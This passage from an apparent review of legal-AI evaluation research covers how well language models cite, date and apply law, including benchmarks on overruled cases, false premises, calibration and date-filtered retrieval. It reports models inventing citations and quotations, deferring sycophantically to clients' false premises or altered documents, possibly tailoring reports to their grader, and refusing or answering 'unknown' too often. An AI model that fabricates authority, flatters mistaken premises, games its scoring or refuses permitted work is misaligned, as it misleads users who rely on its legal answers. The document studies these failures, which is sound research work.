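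Li, Xie and colleagues also tested whether removing untraceable sources would fix the problem. They had a model revise existing reports using only the results of a check on whether the cited sources existed. A Qwen model with access to law and case search had written the reports. After revision, case citations fell from 146 to 104 and nearly all that remained were traceable, but the published score for how well the cases supported the claims fell from 0.83 to 0.76.

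That fall is mostly due to how the score was calculated. Untraceable cases apparently got full marks for support because there was no text to check them against, so removing them lowered the average. Excluding those cases, the score was about 0.79 before the revision and 0.76 after it, so deleting fabricated cases did not improve the use of real ones. When the revising model was also told which sources the report had misdescribed or misapplied, the score rose to 0.95. Some of that gain may come from tailoring the report to the grading method, since the same method supplied the feedback and scored the result.

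### When does a source license a claim?

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests should grade each important claim by whether its authority licenses it. They call this relation warrant and write it as

$$W(c, a, k)$$

Here $c$ is a claim that could change what the user does, such as a statement about a deadline. The authority offered for it is $a$, and $k$ is the legal context, including the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. A claim has warrant only if its authority meets all five conditions:

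1. It exists.
2. It supports the claim.
3. It applies in this context.
4. It is current for the date of analysis.
5. It has the legal status that the answer gives it. A government agency's list of frequently asked questions, for example, is not a binding statute.

A grader also labels how the source relates to the claim. The source may support the claim directly, through a legal inference, or only in part. It may contradict the claim, not address it, or be out of scope because it belongs to another place or time. If valid authorities conflict, the label is "unsettled".

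Magesh and colleagues graded whole answers and assessed grounding only when the answer was correct. Warrant applies to each claim separately, so a grader can record that one sentence has good support and the next has none. This work requires experts, and Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would take them 125 to 250 hours, plus the time to prepare the sources and instructions.

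### Thirty days or sixty

In the main example, a person loses a civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs in a US federal court. The court enters judgment on 1 May 2026, and the person asks a model whether there are 30 days to appeal. The model answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure.

That rule exists, deals with civil appeals and sets a period of 30 days. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party. The Department is a federal agency, so the real deadline is 30 June. Someone who read the model's answer on 10 June would give up an appeal that was still open.

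The answer fails the third condition because the cited rule does not apply to these facts. The grader would record partial support, since the rule supports a narrower claim about ordinary civil cases. The same answer and citation would have been right if the opponent had been a private company. The grader therefore has to know who the parties were as well as compare the sentence with the source. A good answer would give both periods and explain which one applies.

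Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their labels on six such questions. For each, they wrote three answers by hand: one that applied the usual rule, one that refused to help, and one that limited its claim to what the law supported. All 18 answers passed the checks for existence and topic, but five of the six that applied the usual rule failed on warrant. The researchers had designed those answers to fail, so the pilot shows that people can apply the labels, but it does not measure how often models make such errors.

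The pilot also showed a gap in the existence check. Taranukhin and Shwartz write that every answer applying the usual rule cites a real source, but two of the six printed answers cite nothing, and passed because they named no false source. A larger test would need to count missing sources separately. It would also need to show that warrant changes the verdict on real models' answers. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their proposal would be less urgent if warrant rarely changed the verdict.

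### A claim that used to be true

The same test works for a claim that an amendment has made false. Take the claim that a German tenant must object to a termination "in writing", which was true until text form became sufficient on 1 January 2025. Whether section 574b of the Civil Code licenses the claim depends on the date of the objection and on which version the model cites:

| Date of the objection | Model cites the wording in force until the end of 2024 | Model cites the wording in force since 2025 |
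|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2024 | Claim true, direct support | Claim true, source out of scope |
| 20 February 2025 | Claim false, source out of scope | Claim false, source contradicts it |

A citation to "section 574b" alone does not show which version of the section the answer describes. A reader who checks a correct answer about February 2024 will probably open today's text, find "text form" and conclude that the model was wrong. To prove a claim about past law, a citation has to identify the version or when it was in force.

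Whether a source is "current for the date of analysis" depends on which date the grader enters. Suppose a lawyer asks in December 2026 about the objection of February 2024. If the grader enters the day of the question, the old wording counts as out of date and a correct answer fails. The grader has to enter the governing date, 20 February 2024. But later court rulings on the old wording may still matter, so a full record would need both dates. Taranukhin and Shwartz provide for only one, although they want benchmarks to store the version of each source available on that date.

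The scoring rule in *LegalCiteTrust* can penalize correct citations of old law. It multiplies three scores for each citation: whether the source exists, whether the report describes it accurately, and whether it supports the claim. An article of a law in force gets 1 for existence, while an article of an expired law gets 0.5. A report that correctly applied the old Contract Law to a dispute from 2016 could therefore get at most half marks for that citation. If it wrongly cited the Civil Code instead, it would get full marks for existence and lose points only if the judge scoring the report noticed that the Code did not apply.

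## Overruled decisions, false premises and confidence

A court overrules an earlier decision when it declares that courts should no longer follow it as precedent. That declaration appears only in the later opinion, so a citation to *Roe v. Wade* can be accurate even though the case has been overruled. To answer a question about the history of case law, a model has to connect the two decisions and know when the law changed. It also has to notice when the user has assumed a change that never happened.

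### What the models of 2023 knew about American cases

The first large test of this knowledge is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues drew 5,000 decisions at random from each level of the US federal courts: the district courts (where most cases begin), the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. They asked four models from 2023, without a search tool, 14 kinds of question about samples of these decisions. The questions ranged in difficulty from whether a case existed or who wrote the opinion to what the central holding was, meaning the legal rule that the decision stands for.

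For nine kinds of question, the researchers could check the answers against court databases. GPT-4 gave a false answer to 58% of these questions and Llama 2 to 88%, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in between. For the other five kinds, no database had the answers, so the researchers asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. A contradiction meant that at least one answer was wrong, but a model that made the same mistake twice passed the check. For this reason, GPT-4's apparent error rate of 8% on questions about what happened after a Supreme Court decision is probably far too low. It tended to reply that the litigation had ended there, although the Court often sends cases back to a lower court.

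The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases, partly because of one question. The researchers gave the models a case's citation and asked which court had decided it. A citation to the *United States Reports* identifies the court, because they contain only Supreme Court decisions. GPT-4's error rate on this question was therefore 0% for the Supreme Court, compared with 49% for the courts of appeals and 83% for the district courts. When it had to supply a citation or a quotation and the prompt included examples, GPT-4 made more errors on Supreme Court cases than on the others. This may be because it declined to answer more often when asked about the lower courts, since refusals did not count as errors.

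Among Supreme Court cases, errors were most common for the oldest and newest decisions and least common for those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply only for the most prominent tenth of decisions, as measured by their centrality in the citation network. The models also credited too many opinions to a few justices. Llama 2 did this with Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* opinion, and PaLM 2 with John McLean, who is better known for dissents.

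### When the question is wrong

A false premise is a mistaken assumption built into the user's question. Dahl and colleagues tested models on two false premises. They asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled, and they asked about a judge's dissenting opinion in a case where that judge had not dissented. A model passed if it did not supply the requested information.

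The table gives error rates for Supreme Court cases, without examples in the prompt. The first two rows are ordinary questions, for comparison.

| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of overruling, for 279 overruled decisions | 81% | 92% | 86% | 97% |
| Whether two decisions agree with each other | 46% | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| Year of overruling, for 1,000 decisions never overruled | 53% | 82% | 100% | 3% |
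| Content of a dissent that does not exist | 69% | 34% | 99% | 0% |

GPT-4 gave a year of overruling for about half of the decisions that the Court had never overruled, so a date from GPT-4 was poor evidence that an overruling had happened. When the Court had overruled a decision, GPT-4 rarely gave the right year, although the scoring counted an answer that was one year off as wrong.

Llama 2 rarely accepted false premises, but it often rejected them by stating that a real case or justice did not exist. When asked directly whether real Supreme Court cases existed, it said that 30% of them did not. A model that denies everything will pass any test made up only of false premises, so a fair test has to include true premises and score both.

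Newer models avoid some of the mistakes that older ones made. In 2023, ChatGPT described a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, although she was in the majority, and a Justice James F. West whom Congress supposedly impeached in 1933. In March 2025, SCOTUSblog's *We're not there to provide entertainment. We're there to decide cases* reported that ChatGPT no longer made either mistake, even when the writer pressed it. Of 50 questions about the Supreme Court, the 2023 version answered 21 correctly, GPT-4o 29, o3-mini 36 and o1 45.

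The retest is encouraging but small. One writer graded it, few of the questions had a false premise, and the 2023 article could have been in the later models' training data. GPT-4o also invented a quotation from Chief Justice John Roberts when asked only why the Court bans cameras. The article on the retest uses that quotation as its title.

False premises still misled most models in a test of Islamic law. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) based its questions on 38 legal texts from seven schools of jurisprudence, written over 1,200 years. Six of the nine models accepted false premises more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. Adding example answers to the prompt raised acceptance by 3.5 percentage points. Models that accepted more false premises also tended to do worse overall (a correlation of −0.87). In 2023, by contrast, GPT-4 was the most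 accurate of four models but described twice as many nonexistent Supreme Court dissents as GPT-3.5.

A client's story can also contain a false premise. In simulated legal consultations, *DLawBench* (2026) found that models adopted the client's unchecked view of the law and then used their legal knowledge to support it, sometimes inventing that support. A client asking about past law might mention in passing that an email was enough to object to an eviction in February 2024. A model that accepted this would discuss hardship without addressing the email's lack of a required signature.

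Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, instead put false information in the documents supplied with the questions, in some cases by changing an effective date. Their 1,127 questions are about how EU acts from 1953 to 2025 affect one another, for example when one act repeals another or extends its validity. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading text, but they tended to rely on it, and larger models did so more.

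This finding is harder to interpret than findings about false premises in questions. Users usually want a model to follow a supplied statute rather than its own memory. A lawyer given only the altered text could hardly detect a changed date either. The practical lesson is probably to check where the documents come from.

### Measuring confidence

False answers would do less harm if models gave them with less confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Developers could have a well-calibrated model withhold its least confident answers.

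Three of the four models in the 2023 test did not reveal their internal probabilities, so Dahl and colleagues estimated confidence by repetition. They sampled ten more answers to each question, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counted how many agreed with its standard answer. Seven matching answers out of ten meant a confidence of 70%. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), which, apart from a small statistical correction, is

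$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $n_b$ is the number in group $b$. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right. It gives the other half with 50% confidence and gets 40% right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, and the ECE is their average, 0.20. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

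| Model | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 gave the most accurate answers but had a larger calibration error than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so when it was wrong, it was more likely to give the same wrong answer if asked again. Its expected calibration error was 0.31 on questions about the year a case was overruled.

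Rescaling, which adjusts the confidence values mathematically after the test, helped GPT-4 considerably. Llama 2 also improved, but less usefully, because rescaling lowered its confidence below 30% for every answer and so left users no confident answers to rely on.

A model can have a low ECE even when its answers are bad. When PaLM 2 had to give the citations of appeals court decisions, essentially every answer was wrong, but its ECE was only 0.004. The study estimates confidence from how consistently a model repeats an answer, not from how sure it sounds. PaLM 2 rarely produced the same citation twice, so its estimated confidence was close to zero, in line with its accuracy. Someone who asked only once would have seen a complete citation, with no sign that the next attempt would produce a different one.

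### Finding the overruled case in the opinion

Models don't have to rely on memory if the user supplies the overruling opinion. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether models can find what the Supreme Court overruled when they are given that opinion. The test used 236 pairs of overruling and overruled decisions from the *Constitution Annotated*, a reference work by the Congressional Research Service. In each pair, a majority of the Court had expressly stated that it was overruling the earlier decision.

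Five models from mid-2025 received the full text of the overruling decision, including any concurring and dissenting opinions. The median length was about 17,600 words. The longest text had 116,455 words, which probably exceeds the 128,000-token limit that Zhang and colleagues list for GPT-5.

There were three tasks:

1. Name the case or cases that this decision overruled.
2. Did this decision overrule that earlier one? The model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the correct answer was always "true".
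3. Did the earlier decision overrule the later one? The correct answer was always "false", because a court can't overrule a decision that does not exist yet.

| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm a real overruling | Reject a reversed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
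| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the high scores on the third task that the models understand chronology but rely on shallow rules. That conclusion is doubtful for Qwen3, which answered "true" to only three of the 236 questions in the second task. A model that almost never answers "true" will do well on the third task whether or not it compares the dates. The second task has the opposite weakness, because a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score. Mixing in earlier decisions that the Court only discussed or distinguished would make it more informative.

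There were three types of error in the first task. The first was an incomplete answer. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled both *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) and *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989), but one model named only *Gathers*. *Booth* had barred juries in death penalty cases from hearing about the crime's effect on the victim's family. A lawyer who relied on the model's answer would think this rule had survived 1991. The scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers like this one.

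In the second type, which Zhang and colleagues call confusion, the model named a case that the opinion only mentions. *Garland v. Washington* (1914) overruled *Crain v. United States*, but one model answered *Rogers v. Peck*, which the opinion also cites. In the third type, the model named a case that does not appear in the supplied text. For *Garland*, one model answered *Miles v. Graham*, a real case decided in 1925, eleven years after *Garland*. The Court overruled *Miles* in 1939, so the model may have recalled an overruled case and attached it to the wrong opinion. Zhang and colleagues do not report how common each type was.

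### When "unknown" is the better answer

The two strongest models failed the second task in different ways:

| Model | "True" (correct) | "Unknown" | "False" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 178 | 3 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 131 | 5 |

GPT-5 is more accurate, but it also answered 55 times that a decision still stood when the supplied text overruled it. Which model is preferable depends on how much worse such a wrong denial is than an "unknown". If a wrong denial is $k$ times as bad, GPT-5's total penalty is $3 + 55k$ and Gemini's is $131 + 5k$. The two are equal when $k$ is about 2.6. Above about 4.2, a program that always answered "unknown" would be better than GPT-5.

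For a lawyer, $k$ is probably well above that. Lawyers can settle an "unknown" within minutes by looking the case up in a citator, a database that lists how later decisions treated it. A confident "false" gives them no reason to check, so they may cite the overruled case in a brief. People without access to a citator may find "unknown" much less useful, since they might have to read the opinion themselves.

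Declining to answer helps most on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do this well. It correctly named everything the Court had overruled in 173 cases but confirmed only 100 overrulings, so for at least 73 pairs it found the answer in one task but did not confirm it in the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were assessing their own uncertainty and required too much confidence before answering. The mismatch suggests that the wording of the question or the offer of an "unknown" option also mattered. A tool that declines too often is of little use, as with Ask Practical Law AI in the test by Magesh and colleagues.

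*Commit or Abstain?* measured the same choice with models available in October 2026. Each of its 5,314 questions shows a passage from an American court opinion that cites a case, with the cited case's holding removed. The model must pick that holding from a list or answer that none of the options fits. In 1,670 questions, the list contains a similar holding from another case instead of the right one.

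| Model | Picked a holding when the right one was missing | Answered "none" when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| Jev 1.14 | 30% | 26% |

The first four are ordinary language models, all fairly cheap and run with little reasoning, so larger models might do better. Jev is a decision model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It was the most cautious model in the study, but it also rejected about one in four correct holdings. Because it reports probabilities, a user can choose how cautious it should be.

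On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of a held-out set of questions. Accepting its answer only when a second model, pplx-decider, agreed reduced this to 9.4%. However, the share of questions that went to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. By the same calculation as before, combining the models is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as an unnecessary check. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio in legal research, but it is hard to believe that it is below 1.1.

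The test covers only one way that authority can be missing. It does not show whether the models would decline to cite a case whose holding fits perfectly but that a later court has overruled.

### Are older decisions harder?

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the naming task results by the year of the overruling decision. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published scores with Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

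| Model | 1810–1881 (17 pairs) | 1882–1953 (65 pairs) | 1954–2025 (154 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% (17–59%) | 54% (42–65%) | 82% (76–88%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% (41–83%) | 72% (60–82%) | 75% (67–81%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% (6–41%) | 25% (16–36%) | 39% (32–47%) |

GPT-5's 35% comes from six correct answers out of 17, so its true rate for such cases could be anywhere from about a sixth to well over half. Even the top of that range is far below its score for the modern period, so GPT-5 almost certainly does worse on older decisions. The middle group is better evidence, since it has almost four times as many pairs and the gap is still 28 points.

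Zhang and colleagues write that all five models did worse on older cases. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference between 65% and 75% amounts to about two cases in the early group and could easily be due to chance. Qwen3 and Flash-Lite got almost nothing right in any period, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of a case's age.

The paper offers several explanations for the weaker results, including a lack of old texts in the training data, archaic language and different citation conventions, but tests none of them.

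Scarce training text is the explanation that best fits the results of Dahl and colleagues. The models they tested answered from memory and also did badly on the newest decisions, which are in modern English but had attracted little commentary by the time of training. Scarcity is a less convincing explanation when the model is given the opinion. It could still matter, because a model that learned in training that *Dobbs* overruled *Roe* hardly needs the text of *Dobbs* to answer correctly. Asking the same questions without the opinions would show how much the models relied on memory.

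*Commit or Abstain?* reports a related check on its own task. Given only a case's citation, the strongest models picked its holding about three times out of four, so they have memorized a great deal of American case law. But removing the names and citations from the passages lowered accuracy by at most 5.7 points. Those models could evidently also answer from the text, so memory alone is unlikely to explain all of GPT-5's gap.

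Archaic language can't be the whole explanation either. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not clearly do worse on the same nineteenth-century opinions. GPT-5 had already fallen to 54% for a period ending in 1953, and 1940s English should not be difficult for a language model.

Citation style is a plausible explanation for the earliest group's results. Until the 1870s, lawyers cited Supreme Court decisions by the name of the person who published the reports, as in "5 Cranch 61". Modern citations use the volume number of the *United States Reports*. A model may fail to connect the two forms, and so may GPT-4o, which graded whether each answer matched the reference. GPT-4o agreed with a human expert 98% of the time on a random tenth of the answers, but such a sample would include only one or two early pairs per model.

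The older opinions may also have announced an overruling less plainly, though all met the requirement of an express statement. Length probably has the opposite effect, because modern opinions tend to be longer. Researchers could separate some of these causes by rewriting the old opinions with modern wording and citations and rerunning the test.

### Trials by legal historians

*Applying History as Law* explains that some current American litigation, such as gun cases since *Bruen*, depends on old sources. Judge John Bush of the Sixth Circuit suggested at an event in April 2024 that AI could help courts by researching how people once used a word or phrase, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI to Make Originalist Historical Analysis Easier, US Judge Says* (2024). Published tests of models on this kind of research are hard to find.

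A model could also repeat courts' mistakes. Halbrook (2026), a gun-rights advocate, argues in *How a Fake Citation Misled Courts to Uphold Sensitive Place Gun Bans* that the Second Circuit badly misread the founding-era record in *Antonyuk* and that two other circuits then adopted its approach. If Halbrook is right, a model could accurately cite three federal appeals courts in support of a tradition that never existed.

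The available trials are individual experiments by scholars. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How AI Tools Can Help With Legal History Research* (2026) describes one in which a law professor gave Claude Opus 4.6 a page from a sixteenth-century treatise in Law French, the mixture of French, Latin and English that English lawyers once used. Claude transcribed, translated and explained the passage. The professor found the result useful as a first look but could not tell whether it was accurate.

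*What To Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* (Kerr, 2026) describes a longer test that did reveal errors. The law professor Orin Kerr asked the same model, Claude, to compare two printed transcripts of Aaron Burr's 1807 treason trial. He had based a 2021 article on one of them and wanted to know whether the other supported the article. Claude first declined the comparison as too large. It then kept giving wrong page numbers, partly because one file contained two volumes with separate page numbering. When Kerr asked for side-by-side images of the matching passages, only about a third of the first set matched.

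After about 30 rounds of prompts and corrections over a few hours, Kerr had a 22-page memo. According to the memo, the transcripts agreed on every point of substance. Kerr had checked samples of the work along the way but had not yet read the second transcript.

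## Searching the web or a dated database

A model that can look up the law does not have to rely on what it learned in training. In the French tax experiment described earlier, models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly when the researchers selected and gave them the version in force at the relevant time. In ordinary use, the user or the software has to find that version, usually through a web search or a database that stores each version with its dates.

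### How the German test worked

Prior and colleagues compared searching the web and searching a dated database with answering from memory. Their May 2026 test has 312 questions on six German statutes, including the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure and the Income Tax Act.

| Group | Questions | Version that governs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules changed after training | 115 | One that took effect after the models' training cutoff |
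| Older law, one provision | 113 | One that parliament has since replaced |
| Older law, several provisions | 84 | At least one replaced version among several sections |

The tenant's email belongs to the first group and the blood sample to the second. In an example from the third, an auditor approves a company's accounts on 10 March 2020 after carelessly overlooking serious irregularities, and the company loses €1.2 million. At the time, section 323 of the Commercial Code capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap for such companies is now €1.5 million, so a model that used the current text would award the full loss.

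Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and reference answers. Two senior law students and a lawyer checked 697 of them and kept 312, rejecting those where the old and new versions of the law led to the same result. Thirty-nine of those 312 concern the same amendment as another question, so the test covers fewer amendments than questions.

The models answered from memory, with web search, and with two kinds of date-filtered retrieval. In the auditor's case, filtered retrieval works as follows:

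1. A program searches the question for text that looks like a date and finds 10 March 2020.
2. It discards every version that was not in force that day, including the one with the €1.5 million cap.
3. The model names the statute it needs, the Commercial Code.
4. In one setting, the program converts the question and the remaining passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the six closest passages. In the other, the model reads the statute's table of contents and chooses the sections itself.
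5. The model receives the full text of the chosen sections and answers.

A model judge then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, reasoning, legal basis and version. The percentages below are the shares of answers with full marks.

### Rules that changed after training

For the first group, Prior and colleagues used two models whose training data ended before November 2024. The table shows how often the models reached the right outcome.

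| Model | Memory | Web search | Filtered, by similarity | Filtered, by table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |

When answering from memory, neither model gave any answer with fully correct reasoning. Prior and colleagues attribute the correct outcomes partly to luck, since many questions have only two possible answers and guessing would get about half of them right. ChatGPT-5.1 did worse than that, as expected of a model that often applies the old rule where the old and new rules disagree.

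Web search should help with this group, because the current text is usually the right one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 benefited, but ChatGPT-5.1 gained only seven points and got full marks for the version in just 17% of its answers. Each model determined when to search, so ChatGPT-5.1 may have searched too rarely, but Prior and colleagues do not report how often each model searched.

With filtered retrieval, both models got more than 80% of outcomes right, but only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning. A lawyer using these answers would still have to check the argument.

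### Older law

Three stronger models answered the questions on older law. The table again shows correct outcomes.

| Model | Provisions needed | Memory | Web search | Filtered, by similarity | Filtered, by table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | One | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Several | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
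| DeepSeek V3.2 | One | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Several | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

ChatGPT-5.2 scored slightly lower with web search than from memory. The difference is three questions in each group, which could easily be chance. But search improved its arguments on questions about one provision. Answers with fully correct reasoning rose from 12% to 26%, and those with full marks for the version rose from 35% to 45%.

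DeepSeek V3.2 had no search tool of its own, so a script ran a Google search and gave the model short extracts from the results. Its web scores therefore measure how well a model can answer from extracts, which may leave out the decisive sentence or the date.

Every model did better with date-filtered retrieval than with web search, but the sources also differed. The database contains clean statutory text, while a web search also returns commentary, old summaries and incomplete quotations. To isolate the filter's effect, Prior and colleagues removed it for some questions. They report a substantial drop in accuracy but give no figure, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the date filter and how much from the cleaner source.

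Even with the filter, Claude Opus 4.5 got full marks for the version of the law in only 68% to 73% of its answers about one provision, and ChatGPT-5.2 did so in 48% to 56%. The search may have missed the relevant section, or the models may have added rules they remembered. The published scores do not separate these causes.

Questions that needed several provisions were usually harder, but only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.048). With that many comparisons, one such result could be due to chance.

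These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But in the Thai test described earlier, models from late 2026 still missed provisions even when they could search the right version of the law.

### What the refusals show

Under the instructions, the models had to rely only on the legal texts provided and give a fixed refusal if the information was insufficient. The memory setting provided no texts, so a model that followed the instructions literally would have refused every question. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the 115 questions on recent changes, while ChatGPT-5.1 refused none.

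When answering from memory, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions about older law that involved one provision, DeepSeek V3.2 refused 19 and ChatGPT-5.2 refused one. Assuming no refusals were scored as correct, the models were right on 45% to 50% of the questions they answered. ChatGPT-5.2 therefore leads the memory column mostly because it answered more questions.

With filtered retrieval, ChatGPT-5.2 became the model that refused most often. It refused 11 to 15 of the questions on one provision and 12 to 20 of the 84 questions on several provisions, while Claude Opus 4.5 refused at most one in either group. When ChatGPT-5.2 did answer questions on one provision, it was right 80% to 84% of the time, about the same as Opus. Refusing is sensible if the search has missed the decisive section, but Prior and colleagues do not say how often that happened.

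With web search, the models almost never refused to answer. A search nearly always returns something on the topic, even if it is the wrong version, so the results give less indication that the right text is missing.

### Why web search tilts toward current law

Prior and colleagues split the questions on older law at 30 October 2014, halfway between their earliest and latest dates. With web search, the average outcome score was 0.20 to 0.24 points higher for questions about the later period. No other setting showed a significant difference between the periods.

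They think search engines favor recent pages and so return the current text of a law even when the question is about an earlier version. They also cite an experiment in which Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to passages without changing the content. Models that rank search results placed the passages with later dates higher. A tool that uses such a model could rank the right version lower even after the search engine had found it.

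Another possible explanation is that the web contains less about the law of 2007 than about the law of 2020. Examining the pages the searches returned would help distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a web search is less reliable for the older of two past dates.

### A mixed result in Germany and a strong bias in China

Prior and colleagues call their evidence of a bias toward recent law "mixed", while Huang and colleagues found a strong newer-law bias in Chinese cases. The two studies measured different things:

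| | Prior and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Questions written around particular amendments | Facts and claims from real judgments |
| Main comparison | Earlier and later dates, all under replaced law | Cases under old law and cases under new law |
| Task | Solve the case | Name the provisions and the law they come from |
| Expected score from guessing | About half on yes-or-no questions | Close to zero |
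| Change of law | Many separate amendments | One new civil code |

A model that always applied current law would fail questions about both 2008 and 2020, so the German comparison would show no gap despite the model's bias. The lack of a significant gap without web search is therefore weak evidence about whether the models prefer newer law.

The German comparison also has only 197 questions. Even if they were split evenly between the two periods, a gap of less than about 0.14 for a single model would be hard to distinguish from chance.

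To detect newer-law bias, a study needs to test the same models on cases that current law governs and record which version of the law the wrong answers used. Huang and colleagues did both. The first German group can't be used for the comparison because Prior and colleagues tested different models on it and chose rules those models had not seen in training.

The German results suggest that the bias may be weaker there. The reviewers removed questions on which both versions agreed, so a model that knew current law and always applied it would get almost every outcome wrong. The models were right about half the time when they answered from memory. Guessing could also explain this. Many of the amendments change a single threshold or deadline, and a model may know neither version well, whereas every recent model has probably seen a great deal about China's Civil Code.

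Asking each German question twice, once with a date before the amendment and once with a date after it, would help show whether a model has the bias. A model has it if it gives the current rule both times.

### When nobody supplies the governing date

A date filter only works if the program has the right date. Prior and colleagues included a date in each of the German questions. The question about the tenant's email has two, 10 February 2025 for the landlord's notice and 20 February for the objection, but the same version of the law covers both, so either date leads to the right text.

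If the landlord gives notice in November 2024 and the tenant objects in January 2025, the two dates lead to different versions of the law. A program that looks only for dates can't identify the objection as the event that counts. Real case files contain many more dates, such as those of the contract, the payments, the breach and the lawsuit. Huang and colleagues criticize date-filtered search because someone must first identify the decisive event and apply the rules on retroactivity, which the filter cannot do.

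Searching by the right date may still miss relevant law, because newer law sometimes governs earlier events. Even when the old law governs a dispute, China's Supreme People's Court lets judges use more specific provisions of the Civil Code in their reasoning. A filter that keeps only the text in force on the day of the events would exclude these provisions.

Criminal cases can require even more versions of a law, because some countries give the defendant the benefit of the mildest one. A lawyer there may have to compare every version in force from the day of the act to the day of the judgment.

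A safer system would retrieve the version of the law in force on each date that might matter, together with any transitional clauses, and have the model explain its choice of version. Neither study tested this. The German questions include the date, and the Chinese test gives the models no legal texts.

### A model trained to search by date

In the German test, a fixed program handled the dates. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (May 2026) describes LegalSearch-R1, a model trained to include dates in its own searches. This small model, with seven billion parameters, can search the web, open pages and query a database of 16 Chinese statutes. The database holds every version of those statutes and shows when each article was in force.

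When LegalSearch-R1 sends a query such as "2004 notarized will", another language model extracts the dates, article numbers and legal terms. The program removes articles that were not in force during the period and ranks the rest by exact keywords, by similarity of meaning, and by BM25, a standard formula based on how often the query's words appear. It then combines the three rankings:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{3}{60 + r_{\text{keyword}}(d)} + \frac{2}{60 + r_{\text{meaning}}(d)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{BM25}}(d)}$$

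Here $r$ is the article's position in each ranking. An article that comes first for keywords, third for meaning and second for BM25 scores $3/61 + 2/63 + 1/62 = 0.097$. The date does not affect the score, because the system has already filtered by date. If the query gives only a year, the filter covers the whole year and keeps both versions of a law that changed during it.

The developers trained the model by reinforcement learning. It attempted each of 3,584 questions eight times, and training made it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average. The score depended on the final answer and its format, with no separate reward for including a date. The number of dated queries still rose from about 100 to more than 250 over 112 training steps.

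On the final tests, LegalSearch-R1 made 502 and 537 dated queries, while four other search models built on the same base model made between 97 and 227. The paper attributes the whole gap to training. But these counts don't account for how many queries each model made in total, and two of the four other models had no statute database to search.

The next table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The middle column is calculated from the paper's scores for tasks such as predicting criminal charges and answering legal consultations.

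| Model | Reciting an article as of a date | Average of six other legal tasks | Average of six professional exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalSearch-R1 | 96.7 | 49.1 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 63.3 | 48.4 | 66.4 |
| LegalDelta (trained on legal data), from memory | 52.3 | 48.1 | 46.7 |
| DeepPlanner, with web search | 54.0 | 36.7 | 53.9 |
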